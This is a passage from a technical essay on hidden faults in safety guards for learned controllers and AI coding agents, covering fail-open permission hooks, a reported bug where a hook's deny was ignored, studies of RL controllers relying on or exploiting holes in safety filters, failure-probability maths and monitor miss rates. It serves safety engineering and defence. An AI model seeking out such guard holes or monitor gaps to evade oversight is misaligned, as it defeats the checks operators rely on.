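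At Tyler, the machine stopped and displayed a dose far below the one the operator had ordered, so she told it to proceed, as she usually did after a pause. The patient was already hurt, but she couldn't see or hear the patient because the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

### Permission gates that let the action through

A permission gate for a software agent can fail in several of the same ways as a braking system, though it has no parts to wear out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has built-in permission rules and supports "hooks", small programs that users can add to inspect a tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules, so they form a guard layer in the sense used here.

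Hooks fail open by default. According to Anthropic, if a hook crashes, times out or has a mistyped path, the action still goes ahead on most events. A hook can also fail to block an action because it returns the wrong exit code. Unix programs commonly report failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code normally treats that code as an error in the hook and continues. To block the action, the hook has to return 2.

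When a hook fails before a tool call, the user normally sees an error notice, and a call whose hook has timed out must still pass the ordinary permission rules. Recent versions also let users block the action whenever a hook fails. The default lets work continue, like the fail-open gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*, and suits a hook that tidies up code better than one that enforces a policy.

Settings can also weaken a guard while its code stays intact. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Anthropic explains that if a user turns the sandbox on but a missing software package stops it from starting, commands run without it by default. Organisations that depend on the sandbox can set the program to exit instead. Another setting switches hooks off without deleting them,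 so a reviewer who checks only the list of rules in the file would find them all in place. A user's own copy of that setting cannot switch off hooks that an administrator installed.

These are documented choices, but a bug can also stop a gate's correct decision from taking effect. In March 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set up a hook to refuse all file reads. The user's report, *Hooks returning deny do not seem to block tool execution*, includes a log in which the hook ran, returned "deny" and was counted as successful. The agent read the file anyway, so the log was more misleading than no record would have been. A member of Cursor's staff confirmed a known bug in which the agent did not apply the hook's decision to file reads.

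A fault in Cursor's sandbox was easier to notice because the command-line agent displayed a warning. *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session* takes its title from the message that users of a February 2026 version reported seeing. They had lost some isolation, but they knew and could decide whether to continue.

Other projects have had faults like the Cursor bug. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 faults in 11 groups of projects that build or test software around language models. In each case a monitor kept running, but either the evidence it needed didn't reach it or its result didn't reach where it was needed. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering what language models receive and produce, a detector correctly recognised a forbidden pattern, but the toolkit let the text through because nothing connected the detector's result to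 the decision to block.

Liao ran the versions before and after each repair on the same harmless marker. In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected actual enforcement. Five let through content that the repaired version blocked or changed, three let an agent continue past a point where it should have stopped or changed course, and six failed to apply a hook, a limit or an updated rule. Liao examined five of the faults more closely and found that ordinary functional tests still passed because the application itself worked normally.

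The 18 cases cannot show how common such faults are, because Liao searched for repairs that seemed likely to involve them. A random batch of 55 software changes contained none, and a later review of 300 recent proposed changes confirmed one more. It is also unclear how many of these guards had lost a part, because Liao could show that each check failed before its repair but not that it had ever worked.

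## Does a learned controller come to rely on the guard or seek out its holes?

On the track with two walls, the missing left-hand limit does harm only if the controller would have violated it. The worst-case theorem assumes a controller that uses every hole, but a real controller's behavior depends on its training, and training with a guard in place can go wrong in two ways.

A learned controller can come to depend on the guard. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller to raise its reward, a score for what happens after each action. Ten centimetres from the wall, the cart's filter cuts any command above 0.2 metres per second down to 0.2. Commands of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 metre per second therefore produce the same motion and the same reward, so training doesn't favour the safe command of 0.2. The controller may end up proposing any of the three, and its performance behind the filter doesn't show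 which.

Training can also lead a controller to use a hole in the filter. If the filter wrongly permits a shortcut that earns more reward, training reinforces it like any other good route. The controller only has to try the shortcut by chance often enough for the extra reward to affect training.

Training can lead a controller toward a hole that already exists in the guard. A fault that appears after training can't shape what the controller learned, but it may remove protection that the controller has come to rely on.

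### The 2022 ablation study

An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each part does. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The learning algorithms were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current controller's actions, and soft actor–critic (SAC), which also reuses records from earlier versions.

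The study compared four guards: two Simplex switches and two filters that change an action as little as possible. One guard of each kind used a safe set worked out in advance, and the other simulated its fallback to decide when to act. Some controllers trained behind a guard and some without one, with or without penalties. Each set-up had ten random seeds, and each finished controller took 100 tests with the guard on and 100 with it off. Hamilton and colleagues called a controller dependent if its reward and success dropped significantly with the guard off.

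They concluded that controllers sometimes become dependent on the guard, and that training behind one "always runs the risk" of this. Within a single set-up, only some seeds produced dependent controllers. The table gives results for PPO in two-dimensional docking, with a switch that simulated its fallback and a filter whose safe set was fixed in advance.

| Guard | Training | Docked, guard on | Docked, guard off |
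|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No guard | 73% | 27% |
| Switch | Behind the guard | 92% | 34% |
| Switch | Behind the guard, overrides penalised | 73% | 46% |
| Switch | No guard, violations penalised | 91% | 93% |
| Filter | No guard | 61% | 37% |
| Filter | Behind the guard | 96% | 23% |
| Filter | Behind the guard, overrides penalised | 93% | 80% |
| Filter | No guard, violations penalised | 68% | 69% |

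A controller's success rate can fall when the guard is removed even if the controller never learned to depend on it. Removing the switch cut success from 73 to 27 per cent even for controllers that had never trained with a guard, because they were bad at docking safely and the switch had been preventing many of their failures. The filter gives better evidence of dependence, since removing it cut success by 73 percentage points for controllers that had trained behind it and by 24 for those that had not.

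Controllers trained and tested without a guard should do about equally well whichever guard the rest of their batch used, yet their success rate ranged from 20 to 47 per cent across the four batches. Differences smaller than that may be noise.

The clearest case of dependence is the pendulum. In one variant, the training record contained the guard's action in place of each one it overrode, as if the controller had chosen it. PPO controllers trained this way kept the pendulum up for the full 200 steps with the guard on, but for only 65 on average with it off. Controllers trained without a guard kept it up for 200 steps in both conditions.

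SAC controllers showed less dependence. In the docking tasks, however, they rarely docked even with a guard, so they had little success to lose.

Successful docking can also hide unsafe behaviour. PPO controllers that were penalised in training when the filter overrode them still docked in 80 per cent of runs with the filter off, but they broke the speed limits in about 153 of the 391 steps in an average run. Controllers trained without the filter and penalised for actual violations broke the limits about once per run.

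The size of the penalty may explain part of this. Each override subtracted 0.001 from the reward, so 200 overrides subtracted 0.2, while docking earned 1 and each step above the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1. The small penalty did work with the Simplex switch whose safe set was fixed in advance, cutting violations with the guard off from 155 per run to about one. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this kind of switch for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the controller more room to explore.

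A larger penalty is not always enough. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested controllers that play the video game Snake against an enemy snake. In one set of experiments, some controllers lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked, the same penalty as for losing the game. When they later played without a shield, they still did worse than controllers that had never had one. The paper suggests that the penalty taught them less because it applied to moves that could lead to a violation later rather than moves that caused one immediately.

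In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a simulated drifting car heavily at first and less as training went on. This suggests that a controller's reliance on a filter does not always grow, though fewer corrections with the filter on do not establish how the car would behave with it off.

### When the filter has to stay in place

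Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, accept a controller's dependence on its filter as long as the filter stays on. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that ran slightly outside the permitted space. The filter predicted the drone's motion and corrected any command that would lead to a violation. During training, the drone received a penalty that grew with the square of the correction. The table shows how well it followed the path, out of a maximum score of 250.

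| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

A penalty weight of 1 gives the highest score with the filter on, but the resulting drone can hardly follow the path with the filter off. A weight of 10 lowers that score by about 3 points, much less than the typical spread of 14 between flights, and the average score then holds up when the filter is removed. The score measures how well the drone flies, not whether it is safe. With the filter off, the drones violated the constraints at every penalty weight, though less often at higher ones.

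Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that dependence "is not a problem if the safety filter is used during evaluation", which their paper assumes. This is reasonable for a working filter, and they warn against removing it. But a filter with a silent fault still appears to the operator to be in place. The condition protects people only if every constraint that acted during training keeps acting, with the same margins and no extra delay. If the cart's left-hand limit disappears, the filter still runs, but a controller that relied on that limit has lost its only protection at the left wall.

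Dependence can also make the guard act more often. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking task, an average run lasted 327 steps for PPO controllers that had trained behind the minimal-change filter without a penalty, and the filter overrode them in 288 of those steps. Many of these overrides may have been unnecessary, since the filter also acted in about 135 steps per run on controllers that rarely broke a limit without it. Even so, a guard that acts in most steps has many more chances to fail when it matters than one that acts once.

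### A proof that assumes a perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a controller can train without information about the filter or a penalty for overrides and lose no performance in the long run. The filter runs throughout training, however, and has to stay on afterwards.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action counts as safe if it keeps the machine in the largest set of states where it can remain safe indefinitely. Every controller behaves safely behind this filter, so none can earn more reward there than the best safe controller. The best safe controller's actions pass through unchanged and it earns its full reward, so the highest reward behind the filter equals the highest that any safe controller can earn.

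If the filter has a hole, a controller behind it can behave unsafely, and the controller that earns the highest reward may be one that uses the hole. An overcautious filter may block some of the best safe actions, which reduces performance but not safety.

The theorem does not rule out the controller depending on the filter. With the filter in place, a cart controller that always commands full speed towards the wall can get as much reward as one that slows down by itself, so both can be optimal. The proof also assumes that the filter never changes, so it does not cover damage after training.

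Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with each of two filters. The first simulated an escape to a standstill before allowing each action, and the car committed no violations in training. The second used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than in training without a filter. In a task that rewarded fast circling inside a wall, controllers using the second filter received less reward than those using the first, so they gained no visible advantage from their filter's errors.

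### What the 2026 comparisons removed

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot together with a filter that keeps it out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. In one task the robot received a push at the start of each run. It stayed out of the region in 85.45 per cent of runs with FAITH and 21.53 per cent without a filter.

Those two figures come from different controllers, so they do not measure dependence. The unfiltered robot used an ordinary controller that had learned to walk and recover from pushes without safety training. Zhang and colleagues do not report switching off the filter around FAITH's own controller. They did add a hand-designed filter to the ordinary controller, and at its most cautious setting the filter raised the safe share from 21.53 to 84.52 per cent. So a filter can greatly improve the safety of a controller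 that has never trained with one.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to cooperate with a safety filter in a game where each robot tries to cross the other's line. The robots received no description of the filter and no penalty when it overrode them, but they learned tactics that worked while it was on. They won 76.5 per cent of their simulated matches and avoided violations in 90 per cent.

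Wu and colleagues also added the same filter to robots that had trained without it. The share of matches without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, to between 84 and 92 per cent, but these robots still won at most 54 per cent of their matches. In a version with an attacker and a defender, the win rate for one training method fell from 68 to 46 per cent after the filter was added, with no gain in safety. These results support training robots with the filter they will use. However, Wu and colleagues never removed the filter from robots that had trained with it, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the filter failed.

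### Controllers that settle on a hole

FAITH's simpler experiments give the best evidence that training can exploit a bad filter. The task was essentially the earlier example of a cart with mass on a track, but with two lines the cart could cross instead of two walls. The reward was highest 2 metres from the centre, a metre past either line, so the cart always gained by leaving the safe area.

One filter did not account for the limit on braking and allowed speeds up to three times the distance to the edge. At a distance d, the cart can stop only from speeds up to √(2d), and 3d exceeds this when d is more than about 22 centimetres. A controller trained behind this filter scored −187, better than the best safe controller's −219 (scores nearer zero are better), but none of its runs stayed safe, even from starting points where safety was possible. Behind a stricter filter that limited speed to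 half the distance, which always leaves room to brake, 99.95 per cent of runs stayed safe and the score was −241.

FAITH's own filter is a neural network, so it is not a guard layer in the sense used here, but it showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues reduced the maximum weight on safety in its training to a quarter. In the task that rewarded leaving the safe area, the controller then scored −208 and almost no runs stayed safe. In a driving task, the same change left 95 per cent of runs safe and brought no extra reward, so a weak filter does not always lead to unsafe behaviour.

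A good but imperfect filter held up even there. Zhang and colleagues froze FAITH's filter and trained a new controller behind it, with the reward still drawing the cart outwards. On average, 99.98 per cent of runs stayed safe, so any holes were either hard to find or too small to matter much. This figure may be slightly too high, because it uses the safest of three late versions of the controller from each training run.

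These experiments also don't show whether the controllers sought out the holes or just ran into them. A controller that trained elsewhere and headed for the reward might have gone through the bad filter just as often. Telling the difference would require running such a controller behind the same filter.

### Hazards that a controller never reaches

A hole in the guard may have no effect because the controller never goes near it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that can short-circuit a battery if it brings a metal object close to both terminals at once. A learned controller, kept unchanged during the study, moved objects around a simulated workbench.

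Without a filter, the arm carried a carton above the terminals in the default layout and never came within 35 millimetres of both. When the researchers moved the terminals closer together, the smallest distance was still 20 millimetres. A guard with no rule about short circuits would have had no failures in either layout.

How often the controllers touched or came near both battery terminals depended on the layout. With the terminals raised to the height at which the arm carried a can, the can touched both in 4 of 192 runs. A second controller never came within 250 millimetres of both terminals while the battery stood beside its route, but it came within 20 millimetres in 9.4 per cent of runs after Cao and colleagues moved the battery onto the route.

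Neither controller had learned to avoid the terminals. Their usual routes just happened to miss them in the default layout. Anyone who relies on such a route to make up for a missing rule therefore has to check it again whenever the bench, the task or the object changes. The study can't show whether a controller comes to depend on a filter, because neither controller trained behind the filters it tested.

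### Remedies and their limits

In a simulator where mistakes are harmless, a controller can train without a guard and be penalized for actual violations. Hamilton and colleagues found this the most effective approach overall. If training has to stay safe, for instance on a real machine, they recommend using a guard and penalizing the controller when the guard overrides it. The drone results suggest trying several penalty weights and testing each controller with the filter off, since a controller that scores well with the filter on may fail badly without it.

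In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a controller to work without a safety filter. During training, a barrier-function filter corrects unsafe actions, and the reward also depends on how well the action the controller originally proposed meets the safety condition. A real humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid running a filter on the robot, but an engineer could keep the filter and train the controller to be careful as well. The careful controller would help if the filter later lost a constraint, but much less if the barrier function had been wrong from the start, for example by ignoring braking distance, because the controller would have learned the same mistake.

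Penalising overrides also does not close a hole that exists during training. The filter does not override an action that it wrongly permits, so the controller receives no penalty for taking it. The penalty could even make the controller more likely to use the hole if a safe route nearby triggers frequent overrides. A separate check on what happened to the machine could penalise the violation itself, provided the check did not share the filter's error.

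### One missing constraint

None of these experiments trained a controller behind a complete guard and then removed a single constraint, as a hidden fault might. Hamilton and colleagues, the drone study and the Snake study switched off the whole guard. The driving benchmark removed a whole class of constraints, the mission rules, but its controllers had not adapted to them.

The battery study comes closest to answering this question. One of its filters combined a 20-millimetre limit on approaching both terminals at once with a 10-millimetre limit on approaching either one alone. Without the single-terminal limit, 3 of 192 runs were hazardous instead of 2, a difference that could easily be chance. The remaining rule still covered the short circuit directly, and the controller had never trained with either rule.

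Switching off the whole guard is a poor substitute for this experiment. It can exaggerate the danger, because it removes many other limits that matter more than the one that might break. It can also hide a danger, because the controller may fail before it reaches the place where that one limit matters. In the docking task, PPO controllers trained behind the minimal-change filter without a penalty lasted 137 steps on average with the filter off, compared with 327 with it on, and more than three-quarters of their runs with it off failed. A guard missing only one limit could keep the machine running until it reaches the place where that limit matters.

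## How likely is a guard layer to be broken when it is needed?

The danger from a silent fault depends partly on how likely the fault is to be present when the guard is needed. Engineers have long estimated this chance for shutdown valves, fire detectors and other equipment that may sit idle for years. Their main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and they calculate the average probability of failure on demand.

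### A chance that grows until the next test

Suppose a guard works when someone tests it, and silent faults then arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. After t hours, the chance that the guard is broken is about λt, as long as that number is small. The chance climbs in a straight line until the next test, T hours after the first. If the test finds every fault and a technician repairs it, the chance drops to zero and starts to climb again, so its graph looks like the teeth of a saw. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group, takes the average over one tooth:

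(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

A demand that arrives at a random moment finds the guard broken with this probability. With one silent fault per million hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), it is

0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044,

or about one demand in 230. A single guard would have such a fault only once in 114 years, but the fault would then last half a year on average before a test found it. Faults that announce themselves matter far less. If every fault set off an alarm and a technician repaired it within eight hours, the guard would be out of action for only 0.000008 of the time.

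These figures are approximate. The 61508 Association warns that failure rates for similar components often differ from the norm by up to a factor of three in either direction, so 0.0044 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.013.

### Faults that the test misses

Suppose the yearly test finds only 90 per cent of faults, and the rest stay until someone replaces the guard after ten years (87,600 hours). The average now has a term for each group:

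0.9 × λ × 8,760 / 2 + 0.1 × λ × 87,600 / 2 = 0.0039 + 0.0044 = 0.0083.

The few faults that the test misses contribute more than the many it finds, because they have ten times as long to build up. Monthly tests would cut the first term to 0.0003, but the total would still be 0.0047 because testing more often does not reduce the contribution from missed faults.

The ten-year average also doesn't show the rise in the yearly average, from 0.0044 in the first year to about 0.012 in the tenth. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by level. For functions that face at most one demand a year, level 2 covers averages from 0.001 to 0.01. Averaged over its whole life, this guard qualifies for level 2, but it would fall short in each of its last three years.

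### Controllers that need the guard all the time

If the guard is needed once every ten years, an average probability of 0.0044 that it is broken means one accident in about 2,300 years. If it has to prevent harm every minute, the first demand after a fault causes an accident, so accidents happen as often as faults do, once in 114 years. The yearly test almost never comes in time to prevent one. Multiplying the average by the number of demands would wrongly predict some 2,300 accidents a year, so IEC 61508 rates such guards by their dangerous failures per hour instead.

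So the protection the same guard gives depends partly on the controller. A learned controller that stays within the limits on its own places few demands on the guard. The docking controllers trained behind a filter triggered it in most steps, so demands would be frequent even if only a small share of those interventions prevented harm. Going from one demand in ten years to one a minute makes accidents 20 times as common, even though the guard, its fault rate and its tests stay the same.

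### What a second guard adds

Suppose two guards check every action, and either can stop a dangerous one. If their silent faults are independent and someone tests both guards on the same day, the chance that both are broken after t hours is (λt)². The average over the interval is

λ²T²/3 = 0.000026.

Squaring the average for one guard would give 0.000019, which is too low, because each guard's chance of being broken peaks at the same time, just before the test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, derive the same result another way. Either guard may fail first, at a combined rate of 2λ, and that fault lasts T/2 on average. If the other guard fails during this time, both stay broken for T/3 on average. Multiplying 2λ × T/2 × λ × T/3 gives λ²T²/3.

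Independence is a strong assumption. A power surge, a wrong setting or a badly trained technician can disable both guards at once, much as one blow can tear both gauzes of a lamp. Engineers call these common-cause faults, and IEC 61508 describes them with a beta factor, the fraction of faults that strike every guard. With a beta factor of 10 per cent, the shared faults act like the faults of a single guard:

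0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044.

That is 17 times the figure for two independent guards. The second guard still makes a failure about ten times less likely, but it would make one 170 times less likely if the guards shared no faults.

Adding a second guard helps much less if it reads the same sensor as the first. Suppose 60 per cent of a guard's silent faults are in its position sensor. The shared sensor alone still contributes 0.6 × 0.0044 = 0.0026 to the risk, so the second guard removes only 40 per cent of it. A late position reading, like the one that made the cart hit the wall, would give both guards the same wrong position.

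| Arrangement, with a yearly test | Average probability of failure on demand | About one demand in |
|---|---|---|
| One guard, test finds every fault | 0.0044 | 230 |
| One guard, test finds 90% of faults, ten-year life | 0.0083 | 120 |
| Two independent guards | 0.000026 | 39,000 |
| Two guards, 10% of faults shared | 0.00046 | 2,200 |
| Two guards, one sensor with 60% of the faults | 0.0026 | 380 |

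Testing the two guards six months apart helps a little, lowering the figure for independent faults from 0.000026 to 0.000016. It helps more if the technician, after finding a fault in one guard, immediately checks the other for the same fault. Shared faults then last half as long, and their contribution falls from 0.00044 to 0.00022.

### A switch that its own test disabled

All these formulas assume that a test leaves the guard in working order. At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, north of London, a test could leave a guard broken. The Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which together form the Competent Authority for major accident hazards in England and Wales, investigated the 2005 explosion there. Their report, *Buncefield*, describes two devices that should have prevented it.

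On the evening of 10 December, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912. A gauge showed the tank's level on a screen in the control room. At 3.05 the next morning the reading froze while the tank went on filling. The gauge had three alarms, but they all depended on the same reading, so none sounded. A separate switch, set at a higher level, should have sounded its own alarm and closed the pipeline valves, but it did neither.

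Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 5.37. The vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6.01, by which time more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The fire lasted five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. Nobody died, but the explosion injured over 40 people.

The switch was supposed to act when the tank's floating lid rose and lifted a weight. To test it, a technician raised a lever, which set off the alarm even with no petrol near the top of the tank. The technician then had to return the lever to the horizontal, where a padlock held it. The lever could also drop below the horizontal, a position that disabled the switch on Tank 912 and was useful only for detecting low levels in other tanks.

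The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The lever made it possible to test the new switch, but also to disable it by accident. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, was of a type that nobody could check.

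A technician could hear the alarm work, record a pass and leave the switch not working. In the saw-tooth graph, a test brings the chance of a fault down to zero, but this test could raise it almost to one, so testing more often would not have helped.

The gauge was too unreliable to make up for it. It had stuck 14 times in just over three months, or about once a week. At the rate assumed above, one fault per million hours, it would have stuck once in 114 years. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. Any of those faults could have created a demand on the switch if it had come late enough in a filling, so the switch was not a reserve for rare emergencies.

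The two devices were physically separate, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers failed to keep track of faults in either. The Competent Authority points out that each device's failings increased the site's dependence on the other. A calculation that treated the devices as independent would have missed these connections and given a very small probability of both failing. A beta factor can include such shared causes, but only if someone looks for them in contracts and staff training as well as in the wiring.

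### The latent-fault metric for cars

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, sets a separate limit on silent hardware faults. Engineers list the failure rates of all safety-related parts and set aside the faults that could cause the hazard by themselves. Among those that remain, a fault is latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it in time. The latent-fault metric is

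1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all the remaining faults).

The target is at least 60 per cent for integrity level B, 80 per cent for level C and 90 per cent for level D, the strictest. If the remaining faults occur at 1,000 per billion hours, at most 100 of those may be latent in a level D design. These targets come from the second edition, which is still current. LDRA's *ISO 26262*, a page from a maker of software-testing tools, mentions a third edition in preparation but gives no release date.

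The metric is a ratio, so a design with ten times as many faults can get the same score. ISO 26262 has another measure for the overall rate of random hardware failures, and a design has to satisfy both.

A silent fault in a guard normally counts as latent because it causes harm only when there is a second fault, in the part it guards. That is reasonable when engineers have verified that part separately. But a learned controller may command something dangerous while all its hardware works, and then the guard's fault is enough to cause harm. It would make more sense to count such a fault among those that cause the hazard by themselves. The level D target for covering those is 99 per cent, which would allow about 10 faults per billion hours in the example instead of 100.

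### Faults that arrive with an update

The rates in these calculations describe parts that wear out or break at random, but software does not wear out. The chipmaker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, calls design failures "not mathematically predictable" and notes that simple redundancy cannot prevent them, because both copies behave the same way. When the engineer deleted the cart's left-hand limit, the probability that it was missing jumped from zero to one and stayed there.

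The average probability that a guard is broken doesn't show whether guards fail separately or all at once. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots carry the same guard and the average is 0.0044. If the faults are random hardware faults, about four robots have a broken guard at any time, and which four changes from year to year. A software fault could produce the same average if it broke all 1,000 guards at once for 0.44 per cent of the time. In that case, someone who inspected 50 robots would find either nothing wrong or the same fault in every one.

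The test interval also matters less for software faults than for hardware faults. A test that misses a hardware fault because conditions were too mild that day may find it the next year, but a test that misses a software fault will usually keep missing it unless the program or the test changes.

Counting updates makes more sense than counting hours. Suppose a team releases one update a month, and one update in 200 introduces a silent fault. If only a yearly test can find these faults, the guard is broken about 3 per cent of the time. If the team instead tests every update before release and catches 90 per cent of the faults, the guard is broken about 0.3 per cent of the time in the first year. But the missed faults accumulate, and if nothing else reveals them, the guard has about a 6 per cent chance of being broken after ten years. The team therefore still needs to look for old faults, even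 if it tests each update carefully before release.

It can still make sense to give a software guard a probability of failure on demand, because the demands vary even if the program does not. The Therac-25's software skipped its check on one pass in 256, and whether that mattered depended on when the operator pressed the button. The probability therefore depends on the demands as much as on the guard. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* explains the usual hope that a simple monitor, once verified, will perform as reliably as assessed. If retraining the controller changes the demands, the assessed probability may no longer apply.

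The same problem affects learned components that supply information to some guards, such as a camera system that detects pedestrians. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that one overall failure probability is rarely adequate for such components, since they may do well in clear weather and badly in heavy rain. Suppose a guard fails 0.1 per cent of the time in dry weather and 5 per cent of the time in rain. If it rains a tenth of the time, the average failure rate over all hours is about 0.6 per cent. But if half of all demands come in the rain, the guard fails on about 2.6 per cent of demands.

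Herd and colleagues estimate the chance of failure separately for each situation and weight each estimate by how often the situation occurs. The simplest version adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. After 9,998 trials in dry weather without a failure, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. After 98 trials in rain without a failure, it is still 1 in 100. Pooling all the trials would give about 1 in 10,000 and hide how little was known about rain.

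### Monitors that miss things while working

A guard can also fail when it is needed even though nothing in it is broken, because it misclassifies the situation. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025), on attacks against computer systems, describes how to treat a detector as an imperfect sensor with two error rates, the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack and the chance of missing a real one. With several detectors, the model also needs the correlations between their errors, which serve much the same purpose as the beta factor. Some misses are unavoidable, since even the ideal monitor defined in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) has access only to observations, not to the true state of the system.

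*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports tests of monitors for AI agents on 72 recorded runs, 38 of which broke a safety rule. A monitor that looked for dangerous patterns one step at a time caught 17 of the 38. Another, which used the agent's progress to estimate how likely a violation was, caught 36 and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs.

The better monitor's miss rate was about 5 per cent, 12 times the 0.44 per cent for a guard with rare random faults and a yearly test. For a monitor like this, ordinary misses are a bigger problem than breakdowns. The sample is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 per cent. A team would need about 680 violating runs without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a monitor misses no more than 0.44 per cent of violations.

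Records from normal operation cannot easily replace such trials. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for software agents, warns that the rates at which the guard allows and blocks requests are not estimates of its error rates. Estimating error rates requires examples with known right answers.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives an upper limit on a robot monitor's miss rate as the sum of three terms: the designers' target rate, an allowance of 1/(n + 1) for calibrating on only n examples, and a measure of how far conditions in use differ from those in calibration. With a target of 5 per cent, 99 examples and no difference in conditions, the limit is 6 per cent. If the difference is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit rises to 26 per cent. A newly trained controller could cause such a difference even if the monitor is unchanged.

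Several newer guarantees cover false alarms rather than missed detections. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) has a proven limit on false alarms, while the evidence for its accuracy comes from experiments. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines both kinds of error but concentrates on false alarms and leaves missed detections to an appendix. Limiting false alarms is useful because people tend to switch off a guard that keeps interrupting them. But a monitor that has stopped raising alarms altogether would also meet any such limit.

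As in the driving benchmark, a correct alarm also needs a fallback that works. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots that run on vision–language–action policies, in 15 combinations of monitor and test setting. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on detection and timeliness, but intervening on their alarms did not give a better result than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. In five, it did better than intervening on random alarms at the same rate, but so did a decoy with a deliberately reversed signal. Changing the intervention sometimes improved the outcome, but not by enough to make the monitor worthwhile. An estimate of such a guard's probability of failure on demand therefore has to include the fallback, which a count of correct alarms leaves out.

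## How can a hidden fault be found before it matters?

A guard that no longer protects anything can still run, report on schedule and log no errors. Many systems monitor their parts with a heartbeat, a short message that each part sends at regular intervals. According to *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems*, a heartbeat shows only that a part works well enough to send messages, so it misses faults such as wrong calculations. The cart's filter would send every heartbeat on time even if its left-hand limit were deleted.

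Automatic checks can be just as uninformative. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant program, built on language models, that had 827 checks on its own rules and set-up. For months, 67 of these did nothing, because the software looked for each check's code in one field of a file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The software ran an empty instruction instead, which never fails. The problem was discovered only when someone broke a rule on purpose to test a new check, and the check still passed.

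In the longest incident that Wu describes, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup program and the tools used to investigate the problem. Those tools returned empty output, which was recorded as normal during the diagnosis. A log with no fault entries is good evidence that a system is working only if a fault would have produced an entry, and the most direct way to find out is to deliberately create a condition that the safety layer should respond to.

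### A challenge test on the cart

A challenge test gives the guard a command it must block, in conditions where letting it through would do no harm. The Royal Commission's gas cylinder of 1886 tested lamps this way. For the cart between two walls, the tester starts by listing every limit in the written safety requirements, because a list copied from the damaged filter would contain only the right-hand limit, and the filter would pass the test.

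For each limit, the tester then needs a position where the limit applies and a command that breaks it. In the middle of the track, the filter allows up to 2 metres per second, so a command of 1 metre per second to the left doesn't test the limit. Ten centimetres from the left wall, the filter should cut the same command to 0.2 metres per second.

The tester reads the command that reaches the motor, because the filter's log could record a block that never took effect, as in the Cursor bug. An intact filter sends 0.2 metres per second to the left, and a filter without the limit sends 1. The tester also sends a harmless command, such as 0.1 metres per second to the left, which should pass unchanged. Otherwise a filter that blocks everything would pass the test.

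At Buncefield, testing the switch could leave it disabled. The tester therefore restores the normal settings afterwards and tests the guard again to confirm that it still works.

Someone has to repeat the test after every change to the controller, the guard, the fallback, the sensors or the settings. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) call for joint checks after a change to the controller, monitor or backup, covering detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible. If a new load doubles the cart's mass, the filter may send the same commands as before, and only a timed stop will show that the brakes can no longer carry them out.

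### Testing without an accident

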